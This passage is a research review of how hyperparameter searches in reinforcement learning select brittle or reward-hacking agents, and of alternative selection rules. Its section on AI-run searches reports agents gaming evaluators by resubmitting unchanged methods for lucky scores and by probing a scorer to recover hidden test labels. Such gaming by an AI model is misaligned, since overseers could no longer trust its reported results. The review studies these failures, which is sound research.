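Suppose that an answer's true reward equals $u$, the fraction of possible answers with a lower proxy score, except that the top 5 per cent by proxy score are worthless. An answer chosen at random has an expected true reward of 0.45. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score gives an expected true reward of 0.62 with four answers, 0.52 with ten and only 0.07 with 50. With 14 or more answers, this does worse than choosing at random. The same calculation applies to choosing among $n$ independently drawn configurations if $u$ is a configuration's rank by proxy return. A proxy that is accurate for 95 per cent of configurations can therefore be a bad way to choose among even a moderate number of them.

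Khalaf and colleagues need true-reward scores for a sample of answers to find the threshold. Their algorithm uses this sample once to set either $n$ or how strongly a softer version of the method favours high scores. In one test they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5 per cent. From about 50 answers upwards, the softer method earned about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the top scorer. They also trained small reward models on simulated human preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Selecting by some of these proxies raised true reward up to a threshold and then lowered it. Other proxies conflicted with true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

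*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds two patterns in a model small enough to calculate exactly. With one proxy, selecting from more samples raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10. Weakening the drift penalty produced a similar rise and fall. With a second proxy, true reward declined from the start under both methods. Proxy reward rises in all these cases, so telling them apart requires some measurement of true reward.

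### Hacking rates under different training settings

Few studies from 2026 vary ordinary training hyperparameters and report how much the resulting models hack their reward. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting when detectable hacking will begin. The study varied the learning rate, the number of sampled attempts, the model size and the order of the prompts one at a time. These changes shifted when hacking began, and the method predicted which training recipes would start hacking sooner. If two configurations train for the same number of steps, only one may therefore have begun hacking. A search by proxy reward could favour that one, though the study does not test this.

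Other work examines settings designed to prevent hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a larger penalty in the reward lowered hacking rates on two sets of coding problems that differed from the training task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes an alternative to the drift penalty. Performance varied fairly predictably with the strength of the method, but the method still needed tuning for training on human preferences, as did the drift penalty.

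Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closest to a broad test. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to act in small grid worlds converted to text. The models trained on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a square that the agent should avoid, but the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for each step onto an arrow in the right direction, so it can collect reward by moving back and forth over one arrow.

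Before training, all the models scored near the bottom, and the gap between observed and hidden reward appeared only after training. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 while hidden reward ended near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The researchers then tried several changes on smaller sets of tasks. Assigning credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes, encouraging exploration through prompts, and providing a longer record of past moves did not help. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 changed nothing in the tasks with a gap, and 0.1 made the models incoherent and the observed reward very low. A search by observed reward would have correctly rejected 0.1, but no other setting avoided the exploit.

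In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 in observed reward and 10 in hidden reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward, although its training had not finished. Choosing the model size by observed reward would therefore also have selected the model with the higher hidden reward, the opposite of what happened in five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases.

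Boat Race also differs from the CoastRunners game, in which circling the lagoon scored higher than finishing the course. A larger language model with no training on Boat Race completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the trained models earned with their exploit. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, because the trained models found the exploit at once and never tried a full lap. If any configuration had produced an agent that completed laps efficiently, a search for the highest observed reward would probably have chosen it.

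## Observed cases and reported tuning practice

In most of the experiments above, researchers expected the reward to be flawed and measured the damage, but a routine search for higher return can also reveal a flaw unexpectedly. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case on HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal should run to the right as fast as it can. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead, and moved so fast that the MuJoCo simulator broke down.

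### The cartwheeling cheetah

The researchers tuned PETS, an algorithm that plans using a learned model of its environment. The model consists of several neural networks that predict the effect of each action. A planner generates many sequences of actions, uses the networks to predict their rewards, keeps the best and generates more like them. After each trial of 1,000 steps, PETS adds the new experience to its data and retrains the networks. A full run on HalfCheetah lasts 300 trials.

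The researchers tuned three model settings, including the learning rate, separately from five planner settings, such as how many steps ahead the agent plans. Each search could use about 12,000 trials, as many as 40 full runs. In every search, they ranked candidates by average return over the three latest trials. They used an average because ranking by a single trial might favour volatile settings, but averaging over too many would slow the search.

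The best agents retrained with the winning settings earned about ten times the return of agents trained with settings that a human expert had tuned. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the gain was a factor of 1.5 to 2, and on simpler tasks it was smaller. During the search, when PBT tuned the model settings on HalfCheetah, its top five agents averaged around 50,000, while agents that had learned to run well typically scored about 10,000.

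### Why the search method mattered

A cheetah agent has to fall over before it can cartwheel, and it earns less while falling than while running. Suppose it earns a return of 8,000 by running, drops to 5,000 while it stumbles, and would reach 20,000 once it learned to cartwheel. Ordinary PBT lets it continue as long as it stays out of the bottom fifth of the current population. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that records the best agents from earlier in the search and periodically replaces poor performers with them. That variant would probably replace the stumbling agent with the earlier 8,000-point runner.

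They give this explanation for their results with the planner settings, where some ordinary PBT agents learned to roll but the whole population under the backtracking variant learned a fast run. The explanation is plausible but untested. Most random search agents also ended near 10,000 with these settings, even though random search does no backtracking.

Zhang and colleagues describe the backtracking variant as greedier than ordinary PBT because it selects by return more often. This stronger selection kept the agents away from the exploit with the highest return, but only because their performance had to drop before they could reach it. If each step towards an exploit raises the return, as circling the CoastRunners lagoon might, backtracking would preserve the exploit.

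In PBT, a copied agent normally received its parent's past data along with its weights and hyperparameters. When the researchers left out the data, the average return of the top five HalfCheetah agents fell by 25 per cent with the planner settings and 75 per cent with the model settings. Much of an agent's high return therefore depended on data its ancestors had collected, which a list of hyperparameter values does not include.

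That may be why the schedules of changing values that PBT found did not carry over to new runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrained agents' different starting points caused the failure. Configurations with fixed values carried over better between runs, though not between environments. Random search and Hyperband beat both versions of PBT in the HalfCheetah re-runs, but the schedules still did best on Hopper. The researchers recommend fixed values for settings that need to work on repeated runs.

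The overflow error also reappeared in the HalfCheetah re-runs. New seeds exposed the fragile schedules but did not remove the exploit. PBT was probably not needed to find it, since fixed configurations earned the highest returns there.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained 40 agents that differed only in how far ahead they planned, then compared the five with the highest returns and the five with the lowest. The low scorers' networks were more accurate at predicting those agents' own recent experience, because the agents kept falling over and had seen little else. Selecting by prediction error instead of return would therefore have favoured the low scorers. On successful runs by other agents, the high scorers' networks predicted far more accurately. In this respect, selecting by return favoured the less brittle models.

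### Untapped potential or a simulator flaw

Four of the researchers interpret the cartwheel favourably in a blog post, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They argue that it shows how much unused potential existing algorithms have, which good tuning can bring out. PETS was already about three years old, and better settings alone raised its performance above the best published results on a couple of tasks.

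The critical reading is that the search rewarded exploiting two flaws. The reward is based on forward speed and doesn't require the cheetah to run, so a cartwheel is a legitimate way to score. The simulator also let the cheetah speed up until the calculations failed, which no physical robot could match. Lambert and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the solution "exploitative", note that MuJoCo does not model the real world completely accurately, and write that the field's reliance on it had made it possible to game measured progress.

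These readings are compatible. Finding an unexpected gait takes a capable planner, but a return of 50,000 is poor evidence that the planner could make a real robot run. Hand-tuned settings earned a tenth as much on the same HalfCheetah task, which suggests that the hyperparameter search made the exploit more likely. CoastRunners offers no such comparison, because OpenAI mentions no hyperparameter search.

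This case does not show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of configurations produced cartwheels, and they did not compare the highest-return configuration with one chosen by another criterion, such as a limit on speed. Better settings may have made agents capable enough to discover the cartwheel, and selection may then have favoured those that did, but the case does not separate these two effects of tuning. People are also more likely to write about a search that breaks a simulator than about one that finds a good runner.

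### How people tune

Some researchers adjust the reward itself until they like the result, rather than choosing by reward alone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and in all eight cases they had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated this until the driving satisfied them. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may suit only the algorithm and training length used to design it, a risk that Booth and colleagues later measured.

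People who watch an agent can notice and fix loopholes in its reward function, which is an advantage over an automated search. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these driving systems. It is harder to see that a reward function penalizes rare crashes too little. Under seven of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate returns, a car that crashed halfway to its destination got a higher return than one that stayed parked, so a search ranking agents by return would keep the car that crashed.

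They also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function preferred leaving it parked. Let $p$ be the chance of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have equal expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If arriving is worth 10, crashing halfway −10 and staying parked 0, then $p$ is one half. That means one safe trip for each crash, so a car that crashes every 1.5 trip lengths scores as well as one that stays parked. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

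Papers often leave out details that readers need to check the training setup. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten driving publications they examined most closely fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

In the master's thesis *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) trained agents to choose policies in a simple model of the climate and the economy. Wolf used Bayesian optimisation to search for the hyperparameters with the highest mean reward over 100,000 training steps, with one fixed seed for every run. Wolf warns that the search could overfit to that seed, but reports seeing no such effect in practice. Because the mean reward could not distinguish fast, unstable learners from slower, steady ones, Wolf also inspected the reward curves of the top settings and avoided settings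 with unstable curves.

Fixing the seed removes only some of the luck, because agents with different settings soon act differently and so learn from different data. The search sizes also ranged from 32 runs for DQN to 229 for PPO, which gave PPO more chances of a lucky score. DQN's best tuning score was still higher, at 321 against 128, so PPO's extra chances cannot explain why DQN ranked above it.

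More recent protocols vary widely. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains agents to find weaknesses in simulated computer networks, describes running 250 trials per algorithm with no fixed seed and selecting by mean return over 100 episodes in newly generated environments. The new environments guard against fitting one network layout, and the many episodes reduce the noise in scoring a trained agent, but not the luck in training it. If each trial trains one agent and all 250 configurations are equally good, the earlier formula gives an overestimate for the winner of about 2.8 standard deviations of the noise between runs.

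Among the more careful examples, *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* reports only 30 trials per method, but scores each by the interquartile mean of its 20 seeds, which drops the top and bottom quarters before averaging. This limits the effect of lucky runs, but also discards the five worst runs, however badly they failed. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* reports 200 trials for each search and at least 1,000 seeds for the final evaluation, which is feasible because its tasks are small.

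Few researchers could use that many seeds on a large model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many are needed to tell two configurations apart. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\Delta$, the standard formula for the number of seeds per configuration is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

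The two constants set a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With the guide's measured standard deviation of five percentage points, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per setting, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain 99. A comparison with one seed per setting can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points. A search can tolerate some of these errors, since confusing two settings that are two points apart loses only two points, but the same error would invalidate a published claim that one setting beats the other by two points.

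Omi and colleagues found in offline learning experiments that comparisons between algorithms on continuous-control tasks still depended on the tuning budget, even after performance had begun to level off.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a retest that reversed the ranking of two search methods. The researchers searched for extra reward terms using random search and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates scored well. With three seeds per training task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. The researchers then retested three finalists from each method on ten new seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell by 0.096 to 0.179, while those of all three random-search finalists rose. The best retested scores were 0.596 for CMA-ES and 0.632 for random search. The optimiser's curse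 can explain the falls but not the rises, and the paper suggests that the new set of seeds may have behaved differently.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many papers choose hyperparameters by highest return, use a single seed or retest the winner. These examples show the range of practice, but not how common each approach is.

### Searches run by AI agents

Language models now run some hyperparameter searches. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the hyperparameters of another language model's reinforcement learning. Even recent models often misread the settings, for example by confusing PPO's clip range with a limit on answer length, so the researchers supplied written explanations. Most documented cases of agents gaining score from luck or a faulty evaluator come from other kinds of machine learning, so they are evidence more about selecting by score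 in general than about brittle reinforcement learning agents.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models it closed. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better than the others without the training method being any better.

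Other agents recovered hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits. Capping submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Some of the high scores reflected real progress, since the top method also worked on two new sets of problems. Another method worked on one of the two. A trial on a production model produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

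Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) counted such behaviour in later work at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had agents propose ways to reduce faults such as deception in small language models. An automated monitor and a second review flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported method.

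The same problem occurs in a milder form when the agents don't cheat. The researchers point out that their best score is biased upwards because it was selected from about 150 noisy evaluations. They tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the general point that if an evaluator accepts single-seed scores, an agent can raise its score by searching over seeds without improving anything.

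A scoring bug can have the same effect without any attempt to cheat. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent competing to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its scoring code compared text labels with numbers, so it reported zero error whatever the model predicted. The search then selected this unremarkable model as its best candidate. One such bug among hundreds of candidates is enough to determine which one is selected, as in the earlier example of a rare, large exploit.

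*ResearchGym* (2026) reports problems that a human reviewer might also miss in a results table. One agent reused results left over from an earlier run, and another picked its best figures from configurations that could not be combined. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) found that seed luck affected searches for federated learning methods. One winner's lead shrank on new seeds, and another scored slightly below the baseline after five seeds.

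Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, add a check for lucky results to an agent's search for the best configuration. The agent searches quickly, using single noisy runs. An audit then measures how much results vary between seeds, retrains the best configuration on new seeds, and removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which mattered. They tested this method on spacecraft control policies that imitate an expert program instead of learning from reward. In a docking task with a forbidden zone, random search found no workable policy, while the audited policy stayed out of the zone on every seed.

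## Experiments and proposals with other selection rules

Auditing the winner of a search, as Jain and Linares do, can reveal a bad choice but doesn't change the selection rule. Other researchers have changed the rule, usually to prevent one kind of failure. Few compared their rule with selection by highest mean return on the same candidates, so the evidence shows more about each rule's drawbacks than about whether it chooses better agents.

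An invented example shows how far the rules can disagree. Suppose a search for a delivery robot's settings ends with four configurations:

| Configuration (invented) | Mean return | Standard deviation between seeds | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 50% |
| B | 84 | 5 | 30% |
| C | 75 | 10 | 5% |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0% |

Choosing by highest mean return selects A. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives A, B, C and D scores of 60, 79, 65 and 4, so this rule selects B. Taking the fewest collisions among configurations that average at least 70 selects C. Without that minimum, the same rule would select D, whose robot barely leaves its dock. The right choice depends on how bad a failed training run or a collision would be for the robot's owner, which the returns don't measure.

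### More seeds or more configurations

The obvious defence against lucky seeds is to run every configuration on more of them, but then a fixed budget covers fewer configurations. The model used earlier for the optimiser's curse puts a figure on this trade. If true means vary between configurations with standard deviation $\tau$ and returns vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the winner of $N$ configurations with $k$ seeds each is better than a typical configuration by an average of

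$$m_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2/k}}$$

With $\tau=50$ and 300 training runs to spend, the gain in true mean return is:

| Seeds per configuration | Configurations | Gain if $s=100$ | Gain if $s=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 64 | 129 |
| 3 | 100 | 82 | 120 |
| 5 | 60 | 86 | 113 |
| 10 | 30 | 86 | 101 |
| 30 | 10 | 72 | 77 |

When seed noise is twice as large as the real differences, five to ten seeds work best, and using only one loses about a quarter of the gain. When noise is half as large as the real differences, a single seed is best.

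Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, tested the trade with PPO on Cartpole and a pendulum swing-up task. Each search could train 25, 50 or 100 agents in total, on one, three or five seeds per configuration. The researchers then trained the chosen configuration 20 more times and recorded its average reward over training. They repeated each search 40 times on Cartpole and 15 times on the pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better:

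| Search and seeds per configuration | Cartpole, 25 agents | Cartpole, 100 agents | Pendulum, 25 agents | Pendulum, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 1 | 112.0 | 139.1 | −481.8 | −449.3 |
| Random search, 3 | 85.6 | 123.0 | −546.1 | −490.2 |
| Random search, 5 | 69.6 | 105.7 | −694.0 | −444.6 |
| Expected improvement, 1 | 136.5 | 148.5 | −497.2 | −467.5 |
| Expected improvement, 3 | 93.7 | 151.9 | −553.1 | −436.9 |
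| Noisy expected improvement, 1 | 149.7 | 158.3 | −474.7 | −387.3 |

Hertel and colleagues conclude that repeating runs does not help. This is clearly true at the smallest budget, where using five seeds per configuration leaves only five configurations to choose from. At the largest budget, their averages are more mixed. Bayesian optimisation with ordinary expected improvement did better with three seeds than with one on both tasks, and random search did very slightly better with five on the pendulum. The pendulum results overlap too heavily for these small differences to mean much.

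The Cartpole search drew discount factors from between 0 and 1, so many candidates probably performed poorly on every seed, and one run was enough to reject them. In a narrower search around settings known to work, the real differences in performance between candidates would be smaller, so there would be more reason to repeat runs.

Noisy expected improvement, which ran each configuration once but allowed for noise, was the best method at every budget. Ordinary expected improvement treats the best score so far as exact, so a lucky score can keep the search stuck near the configuration that produced it. The noisy version draws many plausible sets of true scores from the statistical model and averages the improvement across them. A version of successive halving, a pruning method, scored 134.4 on Cartpole and −472.6 on the pendulum with 100 agents, below single-seed random search on both.

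### Re-running the finalists

A search can try many configurations with one seed each, then use the rest of its runs on those that did best. In the noisier version of the model above, giving 200 configurations one seed each and the top ten another ten each takes the same total of 300 runs. It raises the expected gain to a little over 100, compared with 86 for the best equal division of runs among configurations. With $s=25$, the extra runs make almost no difference because one seed already ranks the candidates well.

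In the usual two-stage workflow, researchers rerun only the winning configuration. Patterson and colleagues object that this workflow discards all the tuning runs when reporting performance. An ideal experiment would repeat the entire search many times to see how much the outcome varies, but with 100 configurations, ten seeds and 100 repeats, that would take 100,000 training runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a bootstrap instead. The researcher trains each configuration on ten seeds, draws ten results at random with replacement from each configuration's results, and notes which configuration has the highest average. Repeating the draw takes almost no compute, so the procedure needs only the original 1,000 training runs.

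Patterson and colleagues intend this for reporting how well a tuned algorithm performs, but the draws also show how often each configuration wins. If one configuration wins 95 per cent of the draws, more seeds would probably not change the choice, but a 40–35 split between two configurations is a good reason to run both again. The bootstrap only resamples existing results, so it cannot show that a configuration was lucky in all ten runs.

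The optimiser's curse also affects the choice among finalists, so an unbiased report of the winner's score needs a third set of seeds.

### Reshuffled tests and a model's estimate

Supervised learning offers more evidence on rules of this kind. When all configurations are scored on the same validation examples, one can be selected because it happens to suit those examples. Reshuffling draws a new split of the data for each configuration. Schneider and colleagues review experiments by Lévesque in 2018 that tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. Reshuffling improved performance on new data, especially when each configuration was scored on a single split.

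In their own analysis of 500-configuration random searches, Schneider and colleagues found more mixed results. Reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4 per cent over all the settings they examined. When configurations were scored on a single split by how well the classifier ranked examples, reshuffling lowered the odds by 23 per cent and led to better final configurations, but it also made the winner's validation score more inflated. That fits the optimiser's curse, which is larger when the candidates' scores do not share the same random errors. A selection rule can therefore lead to a better choice even when it makes the reported score less accurate.

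The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is to give each configuration new tuning seeds, which gives up the possible benefit of shared seeds. As a compromise, *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* uses the same starting conditions for all candidates in one round of its search over reward terms, and new ones in the next round.

Lévesque found that choosing the winner on a separate selection set made the chosen models worse on new data. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to the selection set leaving less data for the search. Random seeds are unlimited in simulation, so setting some aside for selection only takes more computing time. The objection is stronger when the held-out resource is scarce, such as hours on a real robot.

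In 1997, Andrew Ng proposed not choosing the top scorer. His method estimates how many configurations a researcher can compare before overfitting to the validation data, and uses that number to pick a configuration at a lower percentile. It worked well on noisy artificial data but was too cautious when noise was low. It also suits only random search, where the candidates are independent.

Bayesian optimisation allows a gentler correction, because it already has a model of how scores depend on hyperparameters. Instead of the highest observed score, the researcher can keep the configuration with the highest predicted one:

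$$\mu(\lambda)=\mu_0+k(\lambda)^{\top}\,(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,(y-\mu_0)$$

Here $y$ lists the observed scores, $\mu_0$ is the average score expected before any runs, and $K$ and $k(\lambda)$ describe how closely the true scores of similar configurations are assumed to agree. The term $s^2I$ accounts for seed noise. Suppose one configuration scores 140 and a very similar one scores 100, while both configurations in another similar pair score 130. If the expected average is 100, true scores and seed noise each have a standard deviation of 20, and true scores within each pair have a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts 115 for the configuration that scored 140 and 120 for those that scored 130. Selecting by predicted score therefore favors a configuration with a lower observed score.

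This rule should also help against sensitivity to exact hyperparameter values, since it gives more weight to a high score when neighbouring settings also did well. In Lévesque's experiments it further improved on reshuffling. Hertel and colleagues used it for all their Bayesian searches, so their results do not show how much the final choice contributed. The rule's weakness is that its model assumes bell-shaped noise, while agents' returns often fall into a good cluster and a bad one. The model will also smooth away a narrow peak, even a real one.

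### Penalising unstable agents

None of the rules so far objects to a configuration that fails one time in ten, provided its average is high enough. A lower-tail score does. The standard one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\mathbb{E}\big[G \mid G\le q_{\alpha}\big]$$

where a share $\alpha$ of returns fall below $q_{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a configuration's score is its average return over the worst tenth of runs.

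The difficulty is that rare failures may not appear during tuning. The earlier comparison was between a configuration that scores 100 on nine seeds out of ten and 0 on the tenth, and one that always scores 85. With five tuning seeds, there is a 59 per cent chance that no failure appears, and then every rule prefers the first configuration. If one failure does appear, the first configuration's mean drops to 80, so choosing by mean rejects it, as does choosing by worst score. The two rules can therefore differ only with more than five seeds. It takes 29 seeds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

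Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean return uses all the results, not just the worst ones. If returns are normally distributed, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the average of the worst 38 per cent, so both measures rank configurations the same way. For other distributions, the rankings can differ because the standard deviation also penalises a configuration for occasionally doing much better than usual.

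Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, compared this rule directly with choosing by the average. They ran DEHB searches on four simulated tasks, scoring each configuration after training on three seeds. They repeated every search five times and retrained each chosen configuration on ten more seeds. These are the results when the search tuned only hyperparameters. Each cell gives typical performance, followed by the standard deviation as a percentage of the average:

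| Task and algorithm | Chosen by average | Chosen by average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (landing time) | 265, 27% | 277, 11% |
| LunarLander, SAC (landing time) | 194, 23% | 186, 15% |
| Ant, PPO (distance) | 8,111, 14% | 7,842, 6% |
| Ant, SAC (distance) | 8,282, 21% | 8,216, 13% |
| Humanoid, PPO (distance) | 4,826, 1% | 4,719, under 1% |
| Humanoid, SAC (distance) | 4,881, 18% | 4,466, 15% |
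| Wipe, SAC (dirt removed) | 132, 10% | 131, 11% |

The penalty reduced the spread in every case except Wipe, where a robot arm cleans a table. Performance was worse in six of the seven comparisons, by between 1 and 9 per cent, and better in the other. When the search also adjusted the weights of the reward's components, the penalty made some agents steadier without making them perform worse. With SAC on Humanoid, the spread fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent, and the distance walked rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103. On Wipe, the penalty again gave worse results in this wider search, as the agent removed less dirt and its performance varied more.

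This is good evidence about variation between episodes, which is a narrower problem than brittleness to seeds. The score penalizes the standard deviation between episodes played by one trained agent, so a configuration whose three agents score 100, 100 and 0 in every episode incurs no penalty, although it fails on a third of its seeds. Applying the penalty across seeds would address that, but three seeds give only a very rough estimate of spread.

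### Scoring in environments that training did not use

To protect against distribution shift, a search can score each agent in conditions it did not train in. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, where they trained simulated robots against an adversary, a second network that disturbs the robot's actions and earns reward when the robot does badly. They had a particular reason to use other conditions, because return in such a contest depends on the strength of both the robot and the adversary, and a high return may mean only that the adversary is weak.

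In an experiment that swapped opponents, robots trained against a single adversary earned high returns against it but did far worse against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against three adversaries did well in both cases. Someone choosing agents by final training return would not have seen the first group's weakness.

The researchers therefore chose hyperparameters by average return on a validation suite, in which they changed the robot's mass and its friction with the ground. They then trained ten new seeds and tested them on eight hold-out tasks, which combined high friction on some body parts with low friction on others. Each cell gives the average return on the validation suite, then on the hold-out tasks:

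| Training method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 → 472 | 5,659 → 5,592 | 6,336 → 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 → 913 | 5,593 → 5,664 | 6,349 → 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 → 1,598 | 5,912 → 6,046 | 6,432 → 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 → 1,565 | 6,323 → 6,406 | 6,438 → 3,203 |
| Randomised physics | 2,662 → 1,636 | 3,864 → 3,656 | 6,743 → 3,613 |

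The method with the best validation return also had the best hold-out return for all three robots, which is encouraging for this kind of rule. Validation return did not always rank the other methods correctly. On Hopper, training without an adversary had a slightly higher validation return than training with one, but only half the hold-out return. These results compare training methods rather than configurations, and the paper does not report what would have been selected by ordinary return.

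The suite also requires someone to guess what will change. Vinitsky and colleagues trained with adversaries partly to avoid specifying this, but still had to specify it to select agents. Averaging over the suite can hide failures too. The Half-Cheetah trained with randomised physics came last even though its training covered the same range of conditions as the validation suite, because it learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. *EPOpt*, an earlier method they discuss, counters this by concentrating training on the conditions where the agent performs worst. A hyperparameter search could similarly rank agents by their results in their worst few validation environments.

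*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping* uses the held-out score to guide a much larger search. PPO trains only in a simulator with standard physics, using a reward with extra terms. An outer search adjusts the weights of those terms to raise the ordinary return in 25 validation environments, where two physical properties have between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. On 100 new environments drawn from the same range, average return was higher than with ordinary PPO on all four tasks, rising from 622 to 1,674 on Hopper and from 2,155 to 2,566 on Ant. Training directly on the validation environments did better than this method on two tasks and worse on the other two.

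The search tunes reward weights. In each round it trains 60 agents, keeps the one with the best validation return and starts the next round from it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing among many agents by held-out return, whatever the reward. They say that repeating the experiment with the ordinary reward would separate this effect from that of tuning the weights. That experiment would also directly test this selection rule.

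Ordinary PPO used 30 million training steps. A full search uses the same number for the initial agent, then runs 100 rounds of 60 agents with 81,920 steps each, which adds about 490 million steps. Performance held up on most tasks when one property went beyond the validation range but fell sharply when both did.

Outside simulation, a researcher may have no held-out environments. Patterson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no general equivalent of cross-validation, and that an operator tuning the cooling of a data centre may be unable to try even a few configurations on the real system. Researchers can instead tune on related tasks, as Atari researchers did when they tuned on five of 57 games and kept the same settings for the rest. Patterson and colleagues also suggest learning a simulator from the system's own data and searching there, though any errors in the simulator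 affect which configuration is chosen. The shared-configuration benchmark described earlier also uses multiple tasks, scoring every configuration on several at once.

### Limiting violations

Choosing the configuration with the fewest safety violations invites the problem of the robot that stays in its dock. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid it by considering only configurations that solve the task. They used this rule to tune a Lagrangian method in a simulated city, where an agent must reach a goal without entering a military zone or hitting pedestrians. The sweep covered four cost limits and four learning rates for the multiplier, with three seeds each. Their figures make it possible to compare three rules on the same 16 candidates. Violations are totals over the whole of training:

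| Selection rule | Large map: return, violations | Smaller map: return, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest return | 0.610, 835 | 0.745, 80 or 95 (a tie) |
| Fewest violations among settings that solve the task | 0.602, 773 | 0.717, 77 |
| Fewest violations | 0.000, 206 | 0.717, 77 |

On the large map, the rule reduced return by about 1 per cent and violations by 7 per cent, and with three seeds even the drop in violations could be partly luck. Without the requirement to solve the task, the rule would have selected agents that never reached the goal.

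The definition of "solve" can determine whether a safety rule accepts an unreliable configuration. Several settings had a return of about 0.4, which is what two successful seeds and one complete failure would produce. One of these had only 481 violations. A rule with a minimum return of 0.4 would have selected that setting, while one requiring success on every seed excludes it.

A selection rule can't find a safe setting if the search doesn't include one. Ascari and colleagues also tuned a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation, and on the large map all six penalties they tried produced a return of zero. Changing the algorithm helped far more than changing the setting. In the final comparison on that map, their shield, which learns to predict whether a whole manoeuvre is safe, had 83 per cent fewer violations than the tuned Lagrangian method.

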